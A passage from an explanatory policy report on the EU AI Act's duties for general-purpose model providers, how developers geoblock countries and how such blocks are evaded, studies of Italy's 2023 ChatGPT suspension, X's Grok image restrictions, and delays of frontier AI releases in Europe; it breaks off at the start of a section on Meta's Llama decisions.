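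The São Paulo company could ask the developer for help, but selling the assistant in Lisbon would normally breach the developer's terms. The company is more likely to switch to another model for its European customers or give up the sale.

The São Paulo company might also dispute that it is the provider. Under Article 3(3), a provider of a model develops it or has it developed, and the company did neither. If a court agreed, and the exclusion still protected the developer, no one would have a provider's duties for a model in use in Lisbon. The court could avoid that result by holding the developer responsible despite the exclusion, but the developer would answer that it never supplied the model to the Union market.

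### How clear does an exclusion have to be?

The Commission doesn't explain what makes an exclusion clear and unequivocal. Clifford Chance advises companies to address exclusion explicitly in their documents, even when they see no direct link to the EU. A developer that says nothing about Europe is the provider under paragraph 59. A developer that only refuses European sign-ups probably is too, because it has not told customers elsewhere, such as in Brazil, to keep their own products out of Europe.

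An exclusion is hardest to assess when the developer doesn't take it seriously. The Vancouver developer's contract might forbid European use while its sales staff help the São Paulo company translate the assistant into Portuguese as lawyers in Lisbon write it. The written exclusion is clear, but the developer's conduct makes it equivocal. Slaughter and May note that the Commission's draft guidelines on high-risk systems, which concern a different part of the Act, suggest that a provider may not be able to rely on its terms of use alone. If the Commission took the same approach to models, the developer would also have to act on breaches it discovered.

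Such an exclusion affects only the rules for models. If the Vancouver developer also sold a finished chatbot, the output rule could still apply to the developer as the provider of a *system*.

### Becoming a provider by changing a model

A company can also become a model's provider by modifying it. The European Commission applies this to modifications that significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. It treats the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute as an indication of such a change.

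The annex to the guidelines gives a rough formula for the training compute *C* of many large language models:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

*P* is the number of parameters, and *D* is the number of training tokens, the word fragments a model learns from. Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. A third of that is 2.1 × 10^24 FLOP.

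Suppose a company in Warsaw trains this model further on 10 billion tokens of Polish legal text. This takes about 4.2 × 10^21 FLOP, which is less than 0.1% of the original compute and well below the threshold. If the company retrained all the parameters, it would need more than 5 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. Few companies train on that scale, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

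If a company doesn't know how much compute was used to train the original model and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or a third of 10^25 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. This can be much lower than the threshold it would otherwise use. For the Warsaw company, the threshold would fall to about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which it would reach by training on about 80 billion tokens. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore make its customers more likely to become providers.

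A company that crosses the threshold and places the modified model on the market has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and training summary have to cover only the data it added. But if the original model had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the company must notify the Commission and meet all the obligations for models with systemic risk.

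How a developer distributes its model affects who counts as the modifier. A company that downloads the weights and trains them further is clearly modifying the model. If it orders the same training through the developer's API, the weights stay under the developer's control, which the Commission suggests may be an important factor in deciding which of them modified the model. Later training by the original developer normally counts as part of the same model, unless the developer starts again with a new large pre-training run.

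Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out that the Commission doesn't say whether a company must add up several smaller modifications. If the Warsaw company trained the model on 2 trillion tokens a year, it would cross the one-third threshold in the third year under a cumulative count, but never if each year's training counted separately. Artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Modifying AI Under the EU AI Act* raises a more basic objection, that some modifications greatly change a model's risks with very little compute. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests is one example. The Commission could still treat that as a significant change, because the one-third figure is only indicative. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the figure as if it were the whole test, so most companies will probably rely on the figure.

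### What the open-source exemption removes

Some providers of open models are exempt from both kinds of documentation and from the duty to appoint a representative in the EU. They still need a copyright policy and a training summary. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk, so publishing the weights of its most capable model does not exempt a frontier developer from any of these duties under the AI Act.

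To qualify, the developer must publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use, and must not charge for the model. The Commission also treats some indirect arrangements as charging, such as hosting the model only on a website that shows users paid advertisements.

Under paragraphs 76 to 84 of the guidelines, the licence must let people access, use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider loses the exemption if any of these rights is missing. A licence fails if it allows only research, or if it requires a further licence above a certain number of users, as Meta's Llama licence does at 700 million monthly users.

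A licence that excludes a region almost certainly fails as well. The Commission understands access as the right of "anyone interested" to obtain the model freely. Under paragraph 79, a developer may verify users for safety or security but may not unfairly discriminate between them, for example by country of origin. Basing the exclusion on residence rather than origin doesn't help the developer much, because residents of the excluded region still lack a right that the licence has to give to everyone.

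Paragraph 84 allows proportionate safety restrictions on "applications or domains" where use would pose a significant risk. A ban on using a model to control power stations could qualify, but a ban on using it in Belgium would be hard to defend on this ground, since the same use is no more dangerous in Belgium than in Switzerland. The most defensible regional restriction is probably a download site's refusal to serve users in a country under sanctions, because the developer could argue that obeying sanctions law is not *unfair* discrimination. The Commission doesn't address that case.

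The consequences depend on which region the licence excludes. If a developer releases a smaller model in Europe but bars users in India, it loses the exemption and must write the full documentation. If the licence excludes the EU clearly enough to satisfy paragraph 59, the developer doesn't need the exemption, because it isn't the provider. The São Paulo company would then need the exemption but couldn't use it, because the model's licence is not open in the Commission's sense.

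### Does the exclusion clause reward withholding?

Without paragraphs 58 and 59, a developer could sell only to software companies outside the EU, let those companies serve Europe, and argue that it had never placed a model on the Union market. BioDiritto's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for providers of general-purpose AI* (2025), a summary by a researcher at the University of Trento, describes the rule on integrated models as a way to stop developers from avoiding their duties through somebody else's system.

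The exclusion clause partly reopens that loophole. The Brussels think tank CERRE (2025) argues that AI rules should not favour one supply chain structure over another unless a goal such as accountability clearly justifies it. The clause does badly by that standard. If two developers have identical models in use in Lisbon, and one sells there directly while the other sells through São Paulo and forbids European use, the duties all fall on the first. The second still earns money from the Lisbon lawyers' use of the assistant if it charges for each API request.

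There is a good reason to treat them differently if the exclusion is genuine. A developer that has published its weights cannot recall them, and a ban on European use may be all it can do. If developers were responsible for customers who ignored the ban, a small developer in Peru could owe the Commission a systemic-risk assessment because of a stranger's breach of contract. The exclusion also requires the developer to give up the European market for that model. This is a large loss for a developer like OpenAI, which sells to Europeans directly, but almost no loss for one that never planned to sell there.

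The clause therefore probably does little to make the largest developers leave Europe. It matters more for developers with few European customers, and for individual models that a large developer hasn't yet released there. In both cases, saying nothing about the EU is the worst choice, because any foreign customer can make the developer a provider by selling one product there. A careful lawyer would tell such a developer to exclude the EU by default and remove the exclusion when it is ready to comply. Some European companies would then lose access to foreign products built on those models, even though the developers had no particular objection to serving Europe.

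The Commission could reduce this effect by borrowing from its 2026 transparency guidelines, under which a foreign provider does not acquire duties solely because of unforeseeable use in the EU. A developer that said nothing about Europe would then be responsible only for European sales it could have expected. A developer that excluded Europe but knowingly collected fees from European use would lose its protection. Some models in Europe would have no provider able to document them, but that is already likely when the duties pass to a company like the one in São Paulo.

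## How do developers block a country, and does the block hold?

A developer that excludes a country in its terms still has to work out which customers are there. It infers location from signs such as internet addresses and payment cards. These are wrong for some honest users, and some dishonest users can fake them, so developers usually combine several.

### The layers of a block

A block starts with a list of countries. OpenAI lists the places where it supports its API and treats all others as unsupported. China, Russia and Iran are not on the list. The list doesn't show whether the reason for an omission is sanctions, a local law or a business decision.

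| Check | What it shows | Whom it wrongly blocks | Who gets past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet address | Where the connection seems to come from | A customer on a business trip | Anyone with a VPN |
| Phone number | The country that issued the number | An immigrant who kept a foreign number | Someone who buys a foreign number |
| Payment method | The country of the bank or card company | A student abroad with a card from home | Users of free accounts |
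| App-store account | The country set in the account | A new resident with an old account | Someone who opens a second account |
| Contract terms | Only what the customer promises | A cautious firm that reads them too broadly | Anyone who ignores them |
| Corporate ownership | Who controls the customer | A subsidiary that shares nothing with its parent | A firm that hides its owners |

The most common check is to look up the user's IP address in a database that matches addresses to places. According to OpenAI's *Why can't I sign up due to "unsupported country"?*, people in unsupported places get an error when they try to open an account or create an API key. A VPN (virtual private network) defeats this check by sending the user's traffic through a computer in another country. The check can also fail by accident, because a phone abroad often connects through its home operator. A Spanish tourist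 in Shanghai may therefore appear to be in Spain.

The check can also block honest customers. OpenAI's *ChatGPT and API services in unsupported countries and territories* warns that travellers may lose access and that the error can continue after they return home. It recommends clearing the browser's cookies, which suggests that the check also uses information saved during the trip.

Phone numbers are harder to fake because the user normally has to receive a code. *Where there's a will there's a way* (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024) reports that early ChatGPT users needed both an address and a phone number from a permitted country. OpenAI also blocks internet phone numbers, which people can often get without living in the country. But a market in foreign numbers and ready-made accounts soon appeared in the restricted countries.

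OpenAI also blocks customers who pay with a method from an unsupported country. A student from Hong Kong who lives in Lisbon and pays with a Hong Kong card would fail this check, even though Portugal is supported. App stores have a similar weakness, because an account's country usually depends on its billing details. Someone who moves from New York to Rome can keep downloading US-only apps until she changes her account's country.

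Ownership checks can catch companies that location checks miss. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) reports that in September 2025 Anthropic barred companies with majority owners from countries such as China, including their operations elsewhere. Anthropic cited national security, not an AI law, as its reason. The Decoder reports that the rule covers direct and indirect ownership above 50%, and mentions a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore that help their parent companies get American technology. Such a subsidiary's staff, servers and bank account may all be in Singapore, so a location check finds nothing wrong.

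The 50% ownership line is crude. It cuts off a Swedish carmaker with a Chinese majority owner even if nobody in China would use the model, but not a company whose 49% Chinese shareholder effectively runs it. Indirect ownership is also hard to trace, because the developer has to find the owners of the owners, often in countries with poor company registers.

### Why an API block stops at the direct customer

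An API request usually shows the developer only the address of the direct customer's server. In *API geo blocked in particular countries?*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, one user reports that a request through a Hong Kong VPN failed, and another asks why the first doesn't simply send it from a server in a different country.

Suppose a game studio in Jakarta builds a chatbot on OpenAI's API and runs it from a server in Singapore. OpenAI sees a request from Singapore whether the player is in Bandung or Beijing. The studio can see the player's IP address and could block Beijing, but OpenAI has to rely on the studio to do it. OpenAI's rules cover this case because they prohibit "offering access" from an unsupported country as well as using the service there. OpenAI can close the studio's account if it discovers a breach, but it may have little evidence of one. Even many requests in Chinese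 would be weak evidence, because many people in Singapore write Chinese.

The developer could require the studio to report each player's country, but it would have to trust the studio's reports, and both companies would handle more personal data.

OpenAI tightened its controls on 9 July 2024 after it kept detecting API traffic from China, according to Bao and colleagues. Such controls can stop a server in Shanghai but not a middleman who forwards its requests from Singapore, and businesses were already selling that service.

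### ChatGPT in countries where OpenAI doesn't offer it

Bao and colleagues tried to estimate how many scientists used ChatGPT despite the block. They took abstracts from before ChatGPT's release, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to distinguish the originals from the polished versions. They then ran it on preprints, which are papers that scientists post online before journal publication. In August 2023, the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China and 11% of those from countries with legal access.

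The classifier detects a writing style, and it flagged 2% to 4.5% of preprints from before ChatGPT existed. In the first ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, when it had no major public rival, the study found no significant difference in use between restricted and permitted countries. Over the full period, use was about 8 percentage points higher in restricted countries for biology and medicine, and 2 points higher in a sample of mostly computing, mathematics and physics papers. But that period runs to March 2024, seven months after the Chinese company Baidu opened its Ernie Bot to the public, so some of the later flagged text may come from legal Chinese models. The August 2023 figures are better evidence because they mostly avoid this problem.

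The study concludes that the restrictions were ineffective in science. It shows that they didn't keep ChatGPT out of Chinese laboratories, but it is less convincing on whether they reduced use. Scientists in China have more reason to want help with English than scientists in Britain, so use in China might have been even higher without a block. To allow for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, and use was still 2 points higher in the restricted ones. That helps, but China and Japan differ in other ways, such as the pressure on scientists to publish. Scientists may also be better than most people at getting around a block.

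### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

Italy is a cleaner test because access stopped suddenly and then returned. On 31 March 2023, OpenAI disabled ChatGPT for users in Italy after the country's data-protection authority intervened. The authority said that OpenAI had no legal basis under the GDPR for collecting and storing personal data on a huge scale to train its models. OpenAI restored access on 28 April after responding to the authority's concerns.

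*The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023) was an early study of the block's effect on programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced it in 2024 with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which uses a larger sample and reaches a different conclusion. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covers a longer period. All three papers compare programmers' public activity in Italy and in other European countries on GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code.

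| Study | Programmers | Period | Result in Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) | About 8,200 in Italy, Austria and France | Two working days before the block and two after it began | Software releases down about 50% among users who listed an organisation |
| Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) | More than 36,000 in Italy, Austria, France and Spain | Four working days before and four after | No significant overall change in output; less experienced users slightly *more* active |
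| Bonabi and colleagues | 88,022 in Italy, France and Portugal | Eight weeks before, four during and four after | Output down 6.4% overall and 15.2% among novices |

The 50% drop is small in absolute terms. On a given day, about 2.4% of these users released any software, and the block cut that share by 1.2 percentage points. Their total activity didn't change significantly, and the effect on releases disappeared after two days.

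The two later studies disagree about beginners. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT's mistakes may have been slowing them down, while Bonabi and colleagues conclude that beginners depended on its help. Kreitmeir and Raschky define beginners as every account opened since 2017, about half the sample, and Bonabi and colleagues include only the newest quarter. The first study also mainly records whether a person did any work on a given day, while the second records how much. The longer study is probably the better guide to what four weeks without ChatGPT did, but the fall it finds is clearest in the first week, almost vanishes by the third and reappears more weakly in the fourth.

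Both groups looked for signs that Italians were getting around the block. Kreitmeir and Raschky compared Italy with a weighted combination of other EU countries and found that Google searches about VPNs were 52 points higher than predicted on the first working day and 21 points higher on average over the week. These are points on Google's index of relative interest, not percentages of all Italian searches. Bonabi and colleagues show that the searches returned to normal once OpenAI lifted the block.

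Kreitmeir and Raschky had no data on VPN use, so they looked at use of Tor, a network that hides a user's address by passing traffic through several computers. Ordinary Tor use barely changed, but use of Tor bridges, which are unlisted entry points to the network, rose by 9% to 10%. This is weak evidence that people reached ChatGPT, because bridges help when a government or internet provider blocks access to Tor. Here OpenAI did the blocking, and it would see only the point where the traffic left the network.

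Bonabi and colleagues argue that VPNs barely affected their estimate, because they found a similar fall of 8.7% in the first week alone, before many people would have had time to adopt one. The jump in searches on the first working day makes it doubtful that adoption was that slow. If programmers with VPNs kept using ChatGPT, the true effect of losing access was larger than the estimate.

Nobody knows what share of Italian users got around the block. If Bonabi and colleagues are right about the fall in output, many programmers, especially new ones, did lose access for at least part of the month. The block covered only one service, so some of them could still have used OpenAI's models through other routes, such as GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that stayed available throughout.

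### The restrictions on Grok's images

In January 2026, X tried to block a type of output rather than a country. People had used Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to make sexualised images of real people, including children. Grok is available on Musk's social network X and through its own website and app. X first limited Grok's image editing to paying subscribers, but TechSpot reports that this only stopped free users from requesting edits in public replies to the chatbot. They could still edit images on X's desktop site or by long-pressing an image in the app.

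On 14 January, X announced two further restrictions in a statement that DW quotes. The Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. The Media Leader's *Ofcom investigation ‘remains ongoing’ as X claims to have restricted Grok use* confirms that this restriction applied worldwide. X would also stop users from generating images of real people in bikinis, underwear and similar clothing, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal". TechSpot names the UK as one of those jurisdictions.

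The worldwide restriction had gaps. A day after the announcement, The Washington Times (2026) found that free users could still alter photos through the edit button on an image. It adds that staff at The Verge, a technology news site, could still undress people in photos and put Musk in a bikini. X had promised to restrict the Grok *account*, which may not have included the edit button. Its statement didn't mention the standalone Grok site.

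These tests reveal little about the geographical block. To test the block, someone would have to send the same request from London and from a place where the image is legal, and compare the results.

Regulators continued to pursue the matter after the statement. Malaysia and Indonesia had already blocked the whole chatbot, and California opened an investigation on the day of the statement, according to AP. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, had begun a formal investigation of X under the Online Safety Act two days earlier. On 3 February it set out the next steps in that case and the limits on how the Act applies to AI chatbots (Ofcom, 2026). RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* explains that the European Commission investigated X under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The AI Act's ban on systems that make such images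 came only in July.

Even if X's geographical block worked perfectly, it would leave a large gap, because it only stops people from making images in countries where those images are illegal. A user in a country where the image is legal could make one of a woman in Leeds and post it on X for her colleagues to see. Ofcom says its task is to judge whether a service has taken appropriate steps to protect people in the UK from content that is illegal there. To provide that protection, X would also have to find such images and remove them, or at least hide them from British users.

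### Blocking a service or blocking an output

A developer only has to determine where the user is to block a whole service, but to block a kind of output in some countries, it also has to recognise that output. If the location check is right 95% of the time and the image filter 90% of the time, together they stop about 86% of forbidden images. Users can also reword their requests and try again. If each new wording has an independent 10% chance of passing the filter, a user has a better than even chance of getting a forbidden image within seven attempts.

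A narrower block leaves lawful uses alone. Malaysians lost everything Grok could do, including translation and homework help, while X's plan for the UK removed one category of pictures. But a narrower block only works for laws about outputs. The Italian authority objected to how OpenAI had obtained and stored its training data, and no filter on ChatGPT's answers could have fixed that. A filter also can't satisfy the AI Act's duty to publish a summary of a model's training content.

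A block that some users evade can still do much to keep a developer out of a market. Research on digital piracy, cited by Bao and colleagues, suggests that bans can discourage casual users even when determined ones get through. Businesses are easier to keep out than individuals. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that many organisations forbid VPNs and Tor on their devices, and a bank in Milan is unlikely to build its customer service on accounts that the developer could close at any time. So the developer can give up most of its business in a country even if students there still use the product. The block may also help it argue that any remaining use was unauthorised, which matters under the Commission's transparency guidelines.

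Occasional failures matter much more when a single one is enough to cause harm. One fake nude can humiliate someone even if the filter stopped the previous hundred. Anthropic's ownership rule has a similar weakness, since a well-funded Chinese laboratory needs only one subsidiary whose owners Anthropic fails to trace to get access.

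## How often have frontier models reached Europe late or not at all?

Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have released about 11% of their language models later in the EU than in the US, or not at all. The figure for the UK is about 7%. These estimates come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 study by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. The study covers 375 releases between June 2018 and May 2026.

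Meta had the highest rate, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK, so the average overstates the combined rate for Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. For example, if Meta had made 75 of the 375 releases, it would account for about 20 of the late or missing ones in the EU, and the other three companies' combined rate there would be about 7%.

### What the 68 cases are

GovAI counts 68 delays and non-releases. This is almost certainly the sum of the EU and UK cases, since 11% of 375 is about 41 and 7% is about 26, with a small difference from rounding. A release delayed or withheld in both markets would then count twice. Such overlap is likely because the two markets have very similar data-protection laws, so the number of different releases is probably much closer to 41 than to 68.

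GovAI tentatively names regulation as the main cause in 56 of the 68 cases. In nine it names something else, such as a shortage of computing power, missing language support or a product that wasn't ready. The other three fit neither group. GovAI relied on public sources, so some of these judgements may be wrong, but it would have to be wrong about 22 of the 56 before regulation's share fell to half.

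In these percentages, a minor variant counts as much as a flagship model, and a two-month wait counts as much as permanent absence. For people who mainly want the best model available, Europe's record is better than the 11% suggests. GovAI checked this with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes as an aggregate measure of model capability. The UK never waited for the top-ranked model, and the EU waited only once, for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus in 2024.

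Delays have also become rarer. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in either market. They released a few other models only to selected organisations, and US export controls led Anthropic to withdraw two models. GovAI suggests that delays declined over the longer term because the companies turned from research groups into businesses with proper compliance departments, and because European regulators clarified how data-protection law applies to language models. Both changes happened over the same years, so the study can't separate their effects.

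### Data protection, not the AI Act

GovAI identifies data-protection law as the main regulatory barrier, especially its rules on training with personal data. The GDPR requires a legal basis for using such data, and a developer that has copied much of the public web can't easily ask everyone mentioned there for consent.

Google postponed the launch of its chatbot Bard in 2023 after Ireland's Data Protection Commission raised concerns, according to Oona Lagercrantz of CEPA, a Washington think tank. The Irish regulator supervises many large American technology companies for the whole EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. In September 2024 it opened an inquiry into Google's use of Europeans' personal data to develop its PaLM 2 model, according to *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (2024). That paper also reports that Google, Meta, X and LinkedIn all delayed or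 suspended generative AI launches in the EU during 2024 because of inquiries into their training practices.

Models that handle images, audio or live video seem to have faced greater barriers than text models. Data protection could explain this, since a photograph or voice recording often identifies someone even without a name.

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any releases. Figueiredo (2026) made this the headline of *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, but the finding is weaker than it sounds because the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied during only the last ten of the study's 96 months. Before then, the Act could have caused delays only if companies held models back in anticipation of it. The final months are a little more informative, because the duties applied and companies still released their public models in Europe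 on time. However, the companies knew that the Commission couldn't enforce the duties or fine them until August 2026.

The Act may have contributed to some hesitation over releasing features. It bans most systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, and Lagercrantz mentions uncertainty about whether the ban could affect OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode, which responds to how a person speaks. OpenAI launched the feature later in Europe than in the US, but did so while the legal question was still unsettled.

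### Why did the UK wait less?

The UK kept the GDPR almost word for word when it left the EU. If the text of the law alone explained the delays, the two markets should have similar delay rates. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU enforcing the rules more aggressively and taking longer to explain how they apply to language models.

The launch of Meta's AI assistant fits this account. Meta had paused its plans in both the UK and the EU. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* reports that Meta resumed them in the UK after talks with the Information Commissioner's Office, the British data-protection regulator, while the EU launch remained on hold. A company in the UK has to satisfy one regulator. In the EU, the Irish regulator takes the lead, but other national authorities can object, and one might act alone, as Italy had already done with ChatGPT.

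The comparison is still far from a controlled experiment. The EU has 24 official languages, and GovAI lists language support among the non-regulatory causes. The EU also has the Digital Markets Act, which had no exact British equivalent for most of the period. The gap is only about 15 releases, and because one company decision can cover several models, it may reflect far fewer separate decisions.

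The wait after a US launch varies from product to product. The table lists it for one model and three AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks for a user. OpenAI makes Operator and Dots, and Meta makes Muse.

| Product | Wait in the EU | Wait in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus, web app (2024) | 71 days | None |
| Operator (2025) | 49 days | 29 days |
| Dots for individual Pro subscribers (2026) | 64 days | 64 days |
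| Muse (2026) | 90 days | About 76 days |

The Decoder's *OpenAI launches in Europe and more countries* (2025) reports that Operator reached the EU on the same day as Norway, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Switzerland. Switzerland belongs to neither the EU nor the European Economic Area and has its own data-protection law. OpenAI seems to have grouped these countries for convenience, so a delay can also cover countries where the law behind it doesn't apply. Britain doesn't always get products before the EU. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's video generator Sora was still unavailable in both the EU and the UK in January 2025, weeks after its launch elsewhere.

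### The same model through different channels

Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. Businesses in the EU could use it through the API on the same day as American ones, but Europeans had to wait 71 days to use it in Anthropic's web app. During that time, a start-up in Lyon could have sold them a chatbot built on Claude 3 Opus.

GovAI's summary does not explain the difference, but data-protection law plausibly does. The GDPR puts most duties on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use personal data. Anthropic is the controller when it runs a consumer app. When the start-up in Lyon runs an app through the API, the start-up is normally the controller for its customers' conversations, and Anthropic mostly processes data on the start-up's instructions. Opening the API therefore exposed Anthropic to less legal risk, although Anthropic remained responsible for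 how it had trained the model.

The AI Act can't explain the difference, because the EU hadn't yet published it. Its current rules for models wouldn't give developers a reason for such a split either, since a developer that opens its API to Europeans takes on all the duties of a model provider.

OpenAI did something similar with Dots on 29 September 2026. Le Recul's *OpenAI lance les dots, des agents qui travaillent sans vous* (2026) reports that OpenAI excluded individual Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, without giving a date for their access, but let companies on its Business Premium plan use Dots in every supported region. The common report that Dots were unavailable in Europe was therefore wrong.

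Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (2026) in *Dots opens up* that the launch was limited because Dots needed a lot of computing power and OpenAI wanted to learn how people used them. That explains why OpenAI began with its more expensive plans, but not why a Pro subscriber in Paris had to wait when one in New York did not. Data protection is a likelier reason, since a dot reads the user's connected apps even when the user isn't working with it, and forms memories from what it finds. Business customers would normally take on more of the legal responsibility for that data. If data protection law was again the reason, that would also explain why the exclusion covered Britain and Switzerland, where the AI Act is not domestic law.

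### What the dataset misses

GovAI studied model releases, so its figures provide little information about features built on models already in Europe. Google launched AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results, in the US in May 2024. TechRepublic's *EU AI Rules Delay Tech Rollouts* reports that they reached the EU nine months later, in only eight member states. Most Europeans probably noticed this gap more than the late arrival of a minor model.

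The choice of companies also matters, because all four are large, American and eager to sell in Europe. The study leaves out xAI, the Chinese developers and all the small companies that may never have considered a European launch.

The dataset's starting date also rules out comparing releases before and after the GDPR, which took effect in May 2018, one month before the data begins. The study's closest thing to a control group is the EU–UK comparison, which can only show the effect of differences in enforcement, not of having a GDPR at all.

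GovAI also did not measure the effects of the delays. Its study shows late releases, whereas Markeviciute, in *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, presents it as showing that EU rules are stalling the adoption of AI. A company that waits ten weeks for a new model can usually use an older one or a competitor's in the meantime, so the effect on adoption could be very small. John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study, makes the more modest argument in the same article that policymakers should take delays into account when they design and apply AI rules.

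### Since enforcement began

Since August 2026, no clear case has emerged of a developer withholding a publicly released frontier model from the EU because of the AI Act's model rules. The products that arrived late have been agents. OpenAI's dots reached individual subscribers in Europe on 2 December (OpenAI, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*), although European business customers had been using the underlying model, GPT-6 Astra, since September. Meta's Muse followed on 7 December, about two weeks after its British launch (Faisal, 2026, *Meta Launches Its Muse AI Agent Across the EU*). Anthropic's Claude Duet, a research preview since 21 October, had not reached European consumers by 3 December (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide*).

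Besides complying or leaving, developers can stay and comply badly. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, by AIAL, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, examined the summaries of training data that the AI Act requires. It found that 20 summaries were missing and that no provider had named the specific websites it had crawled, although the Commission's template asks for them. If the Commission tolerates this, the rules give developers little reason to withhold models from Europe. Large fines for incomplete summaries would be a much better test of whether the AI Act keeps models out of the region.

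### Caution or pressure?

Lagercrantz writes that many European policymakers suspect companies of delaying products to make a political point, while the companies say they are just being prudent. A cautious company stays out because it fears a fine or an order to withdraw. A company applying pressure would accept that risk, but withholds the product in the hope that frustrated users and worried politicians will get the rules changed. Outsiders can't tell which motive is at work just from the product's absence.

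GovAI's count of 56 regulatory cases can't show whether companies withheld models because they were worried about regulation or because they wanted to put pressure on regulators. Public sources on why a company withheld a model consist largely of the company's own statements, and a company trying to pressure regulators would blame regulation at least as strongly as one that was really worried. The count would therefore include both kinds of case.

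Publicity is better evidence, because pressure works only if politicians notice it. When OpenAI left the EU out of Operator's expansion in February 2025, it said only, in a post that BGR quotes, that it was still working on making the agent available there. Operator launched in the EU three weeks later. A company that wanted to embarrass the EU would probably have complained more and waited longer. Meta was much more vocal. In September 2024, while holding back AI products in Europe, it drafted an open letter, signed by more than 50 companies, calling for changes in how the EU regulates data for AI. The letter was certainly lobbying, but a company with a real legal problem would also have good reason to lobby.

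The way a delay ends may be better evidence of its cause. A company that delays out of caution should release its product soon after a regulator answers its question, as Meta apparently did with its assistant in the UK. If the company holds the product back long after the regulator has accepted its plans, or releases it after a political concession that leaves its legal position unchanged, pressure is the better explanation. Competitors offer a rougher comparison. If a rival launches a similar product under the same law without trouble, the legal risk was probably smaller than the absent company claimed, unless the two use data differently. Meta, for example, trains on its users' posts, a problem that a company without a social network doesn't have.

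Caution fits the known cases involving Google, OpenAI and Anthropic better. Most of their delays ended within months, and they had little to gain by leaving European customers to competitors. Some Europeans don't regard such delays as a failure. Věra Jourová, then a European commissioner, accepted that products might arrive "one, two months, half a year later than somewhere else" if that made them safer. The consumer organisation BEUC and the privacy group noyb put the responsibility on developers, saying they should build products that protect customers' safety and privacy.

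Internal records would be the strongest evidence of whether a company withheld or delayed a European launch out of caution or to apply pressure. A legal memo advising against the launch, written before any public complaint, would suggest caution. If lawyers had approved the launch and a lobbying department then stopped it, that would suggest pressure.

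## Why did Meta keep models out of the EU, and can a licence do that?

In 2024 Meta withheld the multimodal models in Llama, its open-weight family, from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation. Multimodal models can handle images, audio or video as well as text. The law at issue was the GDPR, not the AI Act. European regulators had objected to Meta's plan to train on people's posts, but none had told Meta to keep a finished model away from Europeans.

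### The dispute over Facebook and Instagram posts

In May 2024, Meta announced that it would train future models on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. It told Axios that it had sent users in the EU more than 2 billion notifications explaining how to opt out, and that it had briefed regulators months earlier and received little feedback. The privacy group noyb complained to authorities in 11 countries, arguing that the GDPR required Meta to ask for users' consent first, not just let them opt out.

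Meta put the plan on hold in June. Axios describes the pause as an order, while heise online's *Meta* reports that Meta withdrew the plan. Meta called it a request from the Irish regulator, and Slator's *Llama 3.2 Launch* reports that data-protection authorities welcomed Meta's decision, which suggests they hadn't ordered it. "Request" is probably the best word, although Meta had a strong reason to comply, since the regulator can fine it 4% of its worldwide turnover. The regulators hadn't ruled that the plan was illegal, and they sent Meta dozens of questions a couple of weeks after the pause.

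In July, Meta told Axios that it would release a multimodal Llama model in the coming months, "but not in the EU". The statement didn't name a law, and Heise online couldn't tell whether Meta meant the AI Act, the GDPR or the Digital Markets Act (DMA), the EU's law on the largest digital platforms. Axios reported that the problem was training on Europeans' data under the GDPR. Later that month Meta released Llama 3.1, which handles only text, and let Europeans use it.

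The training dispute doesn't fully explain the decision. Meta argued that it needed European data so that its products would reflect the region's language and culture. A model without that data would know less about Europe and would probably be a worse product there, but that doesn't explain why Meta withheld it altogether. Withholding the model also wouldn't cure a violation in training. If Meta had unlawfully trained on a Dubliner's holiday photos, it would have broken the law even if nobody in Dublin could download the model.

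A cautious lawyer could still have treated images differently from text, because photos often show people who have no Meta account and so never had a chance to opt out. Open weights add to the risk because Meta couldn't recall the files if an authority later objected, whereas OpenAI had been able to switch off ChatGPT in Italy.

Meta planned to release the same model in the UK, where the law is nearly identical, and complained that EU regulators took much longer to interpret it. Meta acted in the EU before regulators had reached a decision. In Brazil, by contrast, it withdrew generative models after the national data-protection authority had struck down part of its privacy policy, according to *Meta restricts multimodal models in the European Union due to privacy concerns*, an article from DeepLearning.AI.

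### What Meta did once the regulators had answered

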